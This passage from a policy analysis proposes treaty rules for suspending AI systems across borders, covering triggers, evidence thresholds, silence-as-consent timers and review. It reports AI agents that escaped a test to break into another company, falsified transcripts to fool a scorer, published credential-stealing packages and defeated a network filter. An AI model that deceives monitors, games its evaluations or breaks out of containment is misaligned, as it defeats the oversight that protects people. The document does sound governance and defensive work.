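2. conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
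3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the fourth include a model disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

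The harm threshold is much lower than California's. The other three grounds require no harm, so the government could act before anyone was hurt, but they also have no minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that hides a failed test from a monitor has concealed an action, so it could in theory trigger the same emergency power as an agent that hides an attack on a power grid. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate.

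The first ground applies only once somebody has ordered a shutdown, so it cannot justify the first order. The second ground doesn't make clear whether it covers deliberate misuse. If the company in A meant its agents to attack the hospitals, the operator intended the harm but the developer of the underlying model did not. A court could read "developer or operator" either way. C's patients are in the same danger whether or not the company intended the attack, so a treaty should leave intention out of the trigger and consider it later, when somebody has to decide who pays.

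Perez objects that the bill allows emergency orders only for completed incidents, not for imminent harm. The objection is strongest for the second ground, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for the tenth death or find another ground. It is weaker for concealment and loss of control, which can be complete before they do any damage. The bill's optional graduated measures would apply earlier, when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. South Korea's law is more direct, allowing the head of a central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body.

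### Testing the definition on the July incident

If the bill had been law in July 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion would not have met the first ground, because OpenAI did not order the tests to stop until the intrusion was over. It would not have met the second either, because nobody died and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited. It might have met the concealment ground. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated to fool the program they thought was scoring them, but it is debatable whether a scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism.

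Loss of control fits this case best, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company, and they bypassed its restrictions to do it. The exclusion for testing complicates this, because the agents were taking a test throughout.

The government would argue that the exclusion no longer applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once agents reached the public internet on 8 July. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill lists three features of red-teaming, so "other" structured testing must lack at least one of them, which could be the controlled environment. An escape would then not count while the test was still running. The government's reading is more sensible, since the exclusion is presumably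 meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely. But an official should not have to guess during an emergency which reading a court will prefer.

OpenAI might also have argued that the bill did not cover it, because the $500 million revenue threshold counts only earnings from "such technology". Neither model could have earned that much in 2025, because the internal model that did most of the damage was not for sale and OpenAI did not release the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, until 9 July 2026. The bill would cover OpenAI only if "technology" meant its AI products more generally, or if the Secretary changed the definition.

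Reporting laws have similar gaps. Arnold and Llerena tested the July incident against the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They concluded that the incident might meet some of these conditions but would not clearly meet them all, and that increased risk was probably the hardest to show. As they point out, the definition requires a company to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

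The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials.

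LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that California instead list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report even if no harm follows. A suspension clause could use the same approach. It could also end the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts on anyone outside the test. That would have removed most of the doubt about July.

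### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are an earlier attempt to define an international emergency whose nature governments cannot know in advance. They require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). They are only an analogy, because they concern disease and do not let WHO shut anything down, but they usefully separate the duty to report an event from the decision to declare an emergency.

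A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, using four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours, even if it hasn't counted deaths or doesn't know the cause. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires notification, regardless of the answers. For certain other diseases, such as cholera and pneumonic plague, the government must always go through the questions.

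WHO's Director-General then decides separately whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through international spread and may need a co-ordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and a committee of outside experts, but can declare an emergency without either's agreement. In July 2022 the Director-General declared one over mpox although the committee had not reached consensus.

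A treaty could set four questions about an AI system: whether it is causing or threatening serious harm abroad, whether its behaviour is unauthorised or unexpected, whether it is spreading or gaining access to more systems, and whether its operator is unable to stop it promptly. If the answer to two of them were yes, the host state would have to notify the states at risk and preserve the logs. Suspending the system would require a second decision, by whichever body the treaty had chosen.

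In the hospital case, the answers to the first and third questions are yes as soon as C's evidence reaches B. In the OpenAI case, the answers to the second and third were arguably yes on 27 June, when responders found agents using the message board to move through the research network. A notification that day would have come two weeks before the intrusion. But it would have required either a decision by the staff who had decided that the test could continue, or a rule that left them no choice.

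The health regulations have often worked badly. By the time WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, nearly 1,000 people had died and more than four months had passed since Guinea confirmed the outbreak. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. The regulations require a first reply within 24 hours, but China sent its information on 3 January. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many governments had done little in the weeks after the declaration.

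Critics have also complained of overreaction. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic proved milder than many feared, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly said the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. Governments that report promptly may suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

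Some critics blamed the choice between declaring a full emergency and declaring none. In 2024 WHO's members adopted amendments that added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", although the United States has rejected them. A suspension clause would need several levels from the start, because its orders would bind people and a false alarm would cost them money. It should also protect a host that reports a problem from being punished for doing so, for instance with a rule that notification alone is no ground for shutting down its data centres.

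### How likely the danger must be

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence for a suspension should be. Let c be the cost of the suspension, which somebody bears whether or not the alarm is true. Let L now stand for the loss that a real attack would cause, e for the share of that loss that the suspension would avert, and p for the probability that the alarm is true. The expected benefit of suspending is p × e × L, so a suspension pays when peL > c, or

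p > c/(eL).

If a suspension costs $0.2 billion and would avert half of a $10 billion loss, the threshold is 0.2/(0.5 × 10), or 4 percent. The table varies the cost while keeping the loss and effectiveness the same.

| Measure | Illustrative cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one account | $1 million | 0.02 percent |
| Halt a large data centre | $200 million | 4 percent |
| Withdraw a model worldwide | $2 billion | 40 percent |

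A single standard of proof for all three would therefore be a mistake. A clause could allow C to have an account frozen on fairly weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence before anyone withdrew a model worldwide.

At a threshold of 4 percent, most alarms are false. If B halts a data centre 25 times, each time with a 4 percent chance that the danger is real, then on average 24 of the halts are mistakes. The 25 halts cost $5 billion in total, and the one justified halt averts $5 billion in harm, so the policy just breaks even. A government that agrees to such a trigger should tell its public beforehand that most suspensions will prove unnecessary.

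The two states will still disagree if each counts only its own losses. C, which bears L, gains from any halt that might work, while B, which bears c, gains from none. Suppose instead that 5 percent of the harm would fall on B. Its threshold is then 0.2/(0.5 × 0.5), or 80 percent. If its share is below 4 percent, the threshold exceeds 100 percent and B should always refuse on selfish grounds. With a 30 percent chance that the alarm is true, C would want the halt and B would not, even if both were honest and agreed on every fact, and the two countries together would be better off with it. If they agree on a trigger in advance, they can settle on the joint threshold before either knows whether it will be making or receiving a request.

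Whether a signal justifies a halt depends partly on how common dangerous systems are. Imagine a monitor that catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If one system in 1,000 is dangerous, a flagged system has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify halting the data centre. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance falls below 1 percent, which is too low. A second flag from an equally good and fully independent monitor would raise that second figure to about 45 percent. Independence matters because an agent that can falsify one monitor's log may be able to falsify the other's.

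While B investigates, its estimate of p becomes more certain, but e falls as the agents do more damage. If a late suspension could avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for the data centre would rise from 4 to 20 percent. B should therefore investigate first only if it is likely to learn something soon that would change its decision.

The formula also gives C a reason to exaggerate the loss. If C says the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold for halting the data centre drops to 0.04 percent, and almost any suspicion would meet it. C should have to support its estimate of the loss as well as its claim about the source. Even then, the treaty might reasonably set the threshold somewhat above the formula's result, since the formula leaves out the harm of encouraging states to invent emergencies.

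### Attribution and secret evidence

C's evidence may identify a machine, the account using it, or the person responsible. For a suspension, C needs to identify only the machine or the account. A later inquiry can determine who was responsible and what they intended, so C's task is much easier than a prosecutor's.

Even the machine an attack comes from can mislead investigators about who is responsible. During the July intrusion, the agents broke into another customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to reach Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's records could have pointed to a victim. Freezing that application might have interrupted the attack, but the agents could still have looked for another route. According to OpenAI, when it compared records with Hugging Face, the credentials matched, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the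 same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company had all the evidence alone, so a clause should oblige the operator in B to compare its logs with C's at once.

Attackers can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces meant to implicate North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. States can also rely on forged evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The IAEA found that the documents behind some of those reports were not authentic. AI agents can falsify evidence about themselves, as some did in July. The most trustworthy records are those the agents can't access, such as a network carrier's logs or the victim's own.

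Intelligence agencies often refuse to reveal how they learned something. When the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, it pointed to a method of bypassing their safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders could not tell which side was right. In the hospital case, C could show its secret material to a few independent examiners with security clearance, who would tell B only whether it supported the request. If C refuses to show the material to anyone, the treaty should give it no weight. C could still use its hospitals' connection records as evidence, since they are not very sensitive.

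B may itself be withholding evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state often cannot get direct proof of what happens on territory another state controls, and so may rely more freely on inference. A treaty could apply the same rule to data centres. If B refused to let anyone examine the relevant logs, the examiners could treat the refusal as support for C's request, unless B gave a convincing reason.

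Outside investigators currently depend on the company's permission. OpenAI invited the team from METR and Redwood Research to its offices for six days over three visits. It set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The data omitted a small part of the activity. The investigators said OpenAI had been very forthcoming and, except where noted, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that in some editorial judgements they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

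That arrangement worked because OpenAI chose to co-operate, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to halt a system whose owner objected. Perez wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. An emergency clause would need only a narrower right. Two or three approved examiners could see the named account's logs for the relevant hours, under a duty of confidentiality. C's officials would receive the examiners' conclusions but not the logs, so C could not use a false alarm to spy on B's customers.

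### A closed list or a general standard

With a closed list of triggers, operators can prepare for each one, and officials can quickly check whether one applies, even in the middle of the night. But no list will cover everything, as the reporting laws showed in July, and companies or attackers may learn to stay just outside it. A general standard, such as "imminent and serious harm in another state", can cover a danger nobody foresaw. But it also makes it easier for C to call a commercial grievance an emergency, and for B to deny that a real emergency exists.

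The health regulations use both, and a suspension clause could do the same, with different consequences for each. The list might contain three events:

- a system has broken into the networks of a hospital, power grid or other essential service in another state;
- a system has copied itself to computers that its operator does not control;
- a system has escaped a test or disabled its shutdown controls, and is acting on people or computers outside.

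Credible evidence of a listed event would justify freezing the named accounts for a few hours while examiners compared the logs. A danger outside the list could justify the same freeze only if the examiners had first found a serious and imminent risk. Broader measures, such as halting a data centre or withdrawing a model, would need the examiners' approval in either case.

A listed event should require the operator to act, not just allow it to. People may fail to act even when the rules require it. According to Perez, pilots abandon only about 3 percent of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon. OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the test on 27 June and decided they did not need to. If a listed event obliged the operator to freeze the account and explain afterwards, a tired or optimistic employee would have less room to let the system keep running.

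The list will also go out of date faster than governments can amend a treaty. LawAI recommends that a California agency be able to add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without new legislation. The treaty could give a technical committee a similar power, with each addition taking effect after 60 days unless a third of member states objected. States would probably accept this for events that justify a freeze of a few hours, but would want to approve triggers for anything more drastic themselves.

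## When silence counts as consent

Suppose C's request meets the trigger and reaches B at two in the morning, and nobody in B replies. C cannot tell whether B's officials are checking the evidence, asleep, or hoping the problem will go away. C has to keep waiting unless the treaty includes a default-consent timer, which treats B's silence as permission from a fixed time.

Ordinarily, the system keeps running if the host does nothing, but a timer halts it if the host hasn't replied by the deadline, so a host with a real objection has a reason to read the request and reply. The timer may also suit officials who would rather not side openly with C against a large company, because they can let the period run out. But silence may mean that a message went astray, in which case B would lose some control over its territory through a clerical failure.

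The best precedents concern ships suspected of carrying weapons, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The closest rule for AI is in European Union law, and it works on a much slower schedule.

### The maritime protocol

A 1988 convention on the safety of shipping, usually called SUA after the "suppression of unlawful acts" in its title, requires its members to punish crimes such as hijacking a ship. A 2005 protocol extended the list of crimes to terrorist attacks using ships and the transport of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also created a procedure for boarding suspect ships outside any state's territorial sea. In those waters, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The flag state is therefore in B's position, and the state whose navy found the ship is in C's.

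Article 8bis of the *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2005) sets out the procedure for boarding a ship. A state with reasonable grounds for suspicion asks the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and authorise a boarding. The flag state may agree, search the ship itself, join in the search, or decline. Unless it has chosen otherwise, nobody may board without its "express authorization".

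A flag state can choose otherwise by notifying the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It may declare that other members can board and search its ships if it has not responded to a request within four hours, or it may give them general permission to do so without waiting for an answer. It can withdraw either notification at any time. The United States had wanted silence to count as consent for every member, but other governments resisted, and the rule became optional. Some critics still attack the rule as boarding without prior authorisation, although it binds only states that have accepted it.

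This set of options would suit an AI treaty, because a government could join without agreeing that its silence counts as consent. But few governments may agree to that. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), lists 54 parties and reproduces declarations by nine of them. None of the nine accepts the four-hour rule or gives general permission. The IMO may hold notifications that the Dutch list omits, but the list gives little sign that governments want either option.

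The four hours run from the moment the flag state acknowledges receiving the request to confirm nationality. The protocol requires immediate acknowledgement but sets no consequence for failing to give it, so the four hours never begin if the flag state ignores the request. The permission covers only boarding, searching and questioning, and detaining the ship or its cargo requires a separate authorisation. An AI clause could similarly treat silence as permission to freeze a system and preserve its logs, but not to delete a model or seize hardware.

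Denmark's declaration shows that a flag state may interpret its consent narrowly. When Denmark authorises a boarding, it promises only not to complain that the boarding infringed its sovereignty. It also states that Danish authorities cannot authorise another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. If B took the same view of its silence, C could answer a diplomatic protest, but the data centre's operator would have no order to obey and no defence if the customer sued.

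That matters less at sea, because the navy is already alongside and can board the ship itself. C has nobody inside B's data centre, so a default-consent timer for AI needs a law in B that obliges the operator to act solely because the period has expired. B also gives up more than a flag state does, since the data centre is on its own soil rather than in international waters.

### The American ship-boarding agreements

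The United States has negotiated shorter deadlines with individual countries under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which it launched in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The Arms Control Association reported that under the 2004 agreements with Liberia and Panama, two hours without a reply to a boarding request counts as consent. The right is mutual, so Liberia could in principle use it to board an American ship.

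The terms vary from one country to another. Lawyers usually cite the agreement with the Marshall Islands as allowing four hours for a reply, and the one with Croatia as requiring an express answer. Under a 1995 European agreement on drug smuggling at sea, the flag state should decide within four hours where practicable, but its silence does not count as permission. B could likewise accept a deadline without agreeing that silence means consent. If B then missed the deadline, C would have reason to complain but would not get a halt.

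Liberia and Panama had less to lose from treating silence as consent than most host states would. Many ships on their registers are foreign-owned and rarely visit, and neither country has a navy that could search a distant ship. B can send an inspector to the data centre within the hour, so it is more likely to want its own people to look first and has a better claim to the time they need.

There is little public evidence of how these agreements work in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) notes early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure. In the best-known case, in May 2011, an American destroyer intercepted the *Light*, a cargo ship suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which had signed the Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation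 Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005). Belize agreed to an inspection, but the ship's master refused to let the Americans aboard, and the ship eventually turned back. Because Belize had answered, the case did not test a deadline after which silence counts as consent, but it did show that the host state's consent may not be enough if the operator refuses.

### The European Union's safeguard procedure

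Articles 79 and 81 of the EU's AI Act apply a rule about silence directly to AI, adapting a procedure from the Union's product-safety law. When a national regulator finds that an AI system breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not comply, the regulator restricts the system on its national market and notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

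Once notified that a national regulator has restricted an AI system under the EU AI Act, the other national regulators and the European Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act deems the restriction justified, and the other regulators must take appropriate measures in their own markets. The period falls to 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans, such as the ban on social scoring.

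An objection prevents this automatic approval but does not lift the restriction. The Commission consults the regulator and the company and decides within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If it upholds the restriction, every member state must follow it. Otherwise, the state that imposed the restriction must withdraw it.

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now regulators can use it mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including most of its safety requirements, to December 2027 and August 2028.

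Even if fully applied, the EU procedure would do little for C. A regulator can take a product off its own market, but the agents attacking C's hospitals are not for sale there. If B and C were both EU members and nobody objected to C's restriction, B would have to act only after three months, far too late for patients who needed their records. The procedure also depends on a Commission that can settle the dispute and a court that can enforce the result, and few other groups of states have such institutions.

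An AI clause should follow the EU's rule on objections. In the EU, an objection passes the decision to another decision-maker and the restriction stays in place meanwhile, whereas at sea a flag state's refusal is final. If a host could defeat a suspension with a one-line refusal, it would concede almost nothing by accepting a deadline after which its silence counts as consent.

### Hours, months and machine speed

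| Rule | Period of silence | What silence allows |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements with Liberia and Panama | 2 hours | Boarding a suspect ship |
| Maritime protocol, if the flag state has opted in | 4 hours | Boarding and searching a suspect ship |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 30 days | A national restriction stands and others must follow |
| EU AI Act, other breaches | 3 months | The same |

A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots travels 60 nautical miles in four hours, but there is still only one ship to stop. Software agents can spread to other networks in that time. A four-hour timer would have run for almost a third of the time the July agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

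Shutting down a system can take much less time than any of these periods. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of how it controls its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one of these controls, a central system for research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The output also stops if the control system itself fails. A Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the delay to stored permissions that the system checks periodically, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

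The protocol's four hours are more than 400 times as long as the 35 seconds. The comparison overstates the machines' speed, though, because the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop the job. The system also covers OpenAI's research jobs, which run on infrastructure the company controls, whereas a cloud company in B may have no such system for a customer's agents.

An earlier incident at OpenAI shows how long it can take to halt an AI system. On 20 September, an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network's filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by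 hand. A two-hour timer that started with the acknowledgement would have expired half an hour before the company stopped its own system, even though it needed no other government's consent to do so.

A short deadline for a government to respond achieves little unless the operator can act promptly once it expires. Before anyone debates whether a host government should have one hour or two, it would be reasonable to require the host to prove in drills that its large data centres can freeze an account within minutes.

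### How long the host should have

Giving B time to check a request protects it against false alarms, but C suffers more harm if the alarm is true. In a simple model of this tradeoff, p is still the probability that the alarm is true, but c is now the loss from a false suspension only. Let h be the harm per hour while a real attack continues, and T the length of the timer in hours.

If the alarm is true, waiting costs hT. If it is false, B's investigators may discover the mistake before the timer runs out. Suppose the chance that they have done so by time T is 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is the average time they need. With τ = 2 hours, they expose 63 percent of false alarms within two hours, 86 percent within four and 95 percent within six. The false alarms that remain lead to a suspension costing c. The expected loss is then

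phT + (1 − p)c exp(−T/τ).

The first term grows as B waits and the second shrinks. The best moment to stop waiting is when another minute would add as much expected harm as it would save in mistaken suspensions, which happens at

T = τ ln[(1 − p)c/(τph)].

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero. A justified suspension also costs money, but it costs the same whenever it begins, so it does not affect how long the wait should be.

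Suppose p = 0.2, τ = 2 hours, and C wants to halt a large data centre, which would cost $200 million if the alarm is false. If a real attack does $20 million of harm an hour, the expression in the brackets is 160/8, or 20, and the best wait is 2 × ln 20, about 6 hours. If the attack does $200 million an hour, the expression is 2 and the best wait is 1.4 hours. Above $400 million an hour, B should not wait.

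No fixed waiting period would suit both attacks. The protocol's four hours would work quite well in the slower attack, with an expected loss of $38 million, compared with $32 million for the best wait and $160 million for an immediate halt. In the faster attack, the same four hours would give an expected loss of $182 million, which is worse than halting immediately without checking.

The cost of the measure also matters. The next table uses the illustrative costs from the discussion of triggers and the same values of p and τ.

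| Measure and cost if mistaken | Best wait at $20 million an hour | Best wait at $200 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one account, $1 million | None | None |
| Halt a large data centre, $200 million | 6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Withdraw a model worldwide, $2 billion | 10.6 hours | 6 hours |

Freezing an account costs so little that B should freeze it first and check afterwards, even if four in five alarms are false. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the attack does less than $2 million of harm an hour.

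The effect of slower investigation by B depends on how fast the attack does harm. If B's investigators needed ten hours on average instead of two, the best wait before halting the data centre would rise to about 14 hours in the slower attack but fall to zero in the faster one. A host that investigates slowly can ask for more time when the harm is slow. In a fast attack, its investigators are unlikely to learn anything before the damage is done, so waiting for them makes little sense.

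The model assumes that the harm accumulates evenly, that a suspension ends it, and that B never mistakes a real attack for a false alarm. Agents that steal a hospital's passwords in the first ten minutes break the first assumption, and agents that can copy themselves elsewhere break the second. Both are reasons to shorten the timer. If B's investigators sometimes clear a real attack by mistake, extra time for checking is worth less than the formula suggests. Because h and p are also hard to estimate during an emergency, a treaty should fix a few periods in advance, by type of measure and rough severity.

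### Ways to defeat a timer

A host could stall by answering without deciding anything. The maritime protocol grants permission only if there is "no response", so even a message asking for patience seems to prevent it. B could set up an automatic reply that every request is under review. The clause should therefore accept as an answer only a halt or an objection that names a specific mistake, such as the wrong account, and confirms that the operator has preserved the logs. B could get one extension of perhaps an hour if it slowed the suspected account in the meantime. A proper objection would send the dispute straight to the independent examiners. Deadlines help much more against neglect than against refusal, so these rules would not force a hostile government to comply.

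Forged requests are more dangerous under a timer than without one. A forger normally has to persuade an official, but under a timer only has to send a plausible request when nobody is likely to read it. A company could shut down a competitor this way. The attacking agents might forge a request to suspend the AI system that a hospital was using to defend itself. C should have to sign each request with a cryptographic key that the two governments exchanged in advance, and C's duty officer should confirm it through a separate channel. The attacking agents may already be inside C's government networks, and the agents in July used stolen credentials, so C should keep the key on a device with no network connection and require two officials to approve its use.

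Unstaffed contact points cause the opposite problem. If the clock starts when B acknowledges a request, as it does under the protocol, B can avoid the timer by leaving the office empty. One American ship-boarding agreement gives the requested state up to two hours to acknowledge a request, which could double a two-hour timer. For AI requests, a computer could verify C's signature and issue a receipt within seconds. The clock would start when the request reached both B's main office and its registered backup, and the treaty's secretariat could certify delivery if B's equipment was down.

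Treating silence as consent is hard on a small country with few trained officials, because its silence would count even if no one was on duty to answer a request. Several small countries could share a duty office if each gave it the power to order a freeze. The protocol requires every member to designate a contact authority and to report changes promptly. An AI treaty could add unannounced test requests to check which offices respond.

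C could also send more requests than B can read. If B's office can properly examine five requests in four hours and receives fifty, B consents to the other forty-five by default. The treaty could allow each requesting state only three open timers against the same host and require an express answer to any further requests. A real attack might use dozens of accounts, so C should be able to list several in one request, as long as it supplies evidence for each.

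Several allied governments could still flood B with requests together. A second cap could limit the total number of timers running against one host, with the requesting states agreeing on which cases came first. This cap should have a minimum based on the computing capacity that B hosts. Otherwise, B could lower its own cap by hiring fewer people.

### Acting first and confirming later

The calculation for freezing an account suggests removing the wait. The operator would act as soon as it received an authenticated request, and B would check the evidence while the system was paused. Silence would then affect only whether the suspension continued.

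The case for acting first is stronger if the system can restart quickly. The $200 million figure for a false suspension of the data centre assumes that the whole loss occurs once the machines stop. If the loss instead builds up at $10 million an hour until B discovers the mistake, and investigators need two hours on average, a false suspension would cost only about $20 million. With that figure, the formula gives a best wait of 1.4 hours instead of 6 in the slower attack, and zero instead of 1.4 hours in the faster one.

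Some losses remain after a system restarts. A long scientific computation may have to begin again, or a clinic that lost access to its records for an hour may have harmed a patient. If most of the loss comes in the first few minutes, as in the original example, B needs time to check before the halt and gains little from checking afterwards. Operators could register such systems so that B knows which ones to check before stopping them.

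Acting first also shifts power towards the requesting state, C. Once the system has stopped, B has to justify restarting it, and the official who restarts it will be blamed if the attack resumes. C may then be less willing to share more evidence, because it already has what it wanted. Under the EU's rule, a restriction becomes accepted if nobody objects. In an emergency this would make the problem worse, because a mistaken freeze could become permanent through neglect. The opposite default is safer for a temporary suspension. B's silence may allow the freeze to start, but the freeze ends unless somebody renews it.

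A clause could choose between the two approaches according to the size of the measure. The operator would freeze a named account immediately and tell B. Halting a data centre would require B to agree or a timer to run out, perhaps after two hours, or after one hour if examiners had found that the harm was spreading. Withdrawing a model worldwide would always require an express answer from the state that governs its supplier. The formula would let silence count as consent here too, after six to eleven hours, but few governments would accept that a missed message could cut off every customer of one of their largest companies.

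In the hospital case, C's signed request reaches B and the operator at 2:00 a.m., and the operator freezes the account within minutes. If the attack continues from other machines in the same building, C asks for a wider halt at 2:30. B's duty officer has until 4:30 to agree, identify a mistake or choose a narrower measure. If the officer does none of these, B's law requires the operator to halt the building's machines. B's officials will probably answer before the deadline, since the operator will be calling them too.

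## How a suspension ends and who reviews it

After the operator in B freezes the account, somebody has to decide when to lift the freeze. Governments have very rarely made this decision about AI. The best-documented case is the American order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

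On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the administration that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, mostly from unnamed sources. An official said the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The models stayed online. A written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable.

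The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. A Bloomberg report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), adds that the order applied "until further notice", threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, which seems to have been what the government wanted. Anthropic's chief executive told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on a call that evening that the company could no longer have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

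Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

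The administration's supporters described the danger as more serious and Anthropic as less co-operative. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

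Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable stayed barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

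The episode shows that a halt can take much longer to lift than to carry out when nobody has settled in advance how it will end. Anthropic withdrew the models less than five hours after the letter, but needed 18 days of negotiation to get the order lifted. The episode cannot show whether states would honour advance consent, or whether a treaty body would judge evidence well. It was one state's export measure against a company under its own law, and no agents were attacking anyone. In the hospital example, it would be State A acting alone, with no request from C and no consent from B.

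On 18 June, while the order was in force, four representatives from both parties wrote to the department asking what criteria it would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The letter that lifted the controls did not answer these questions for future suspensions. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, with no defined criteria and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

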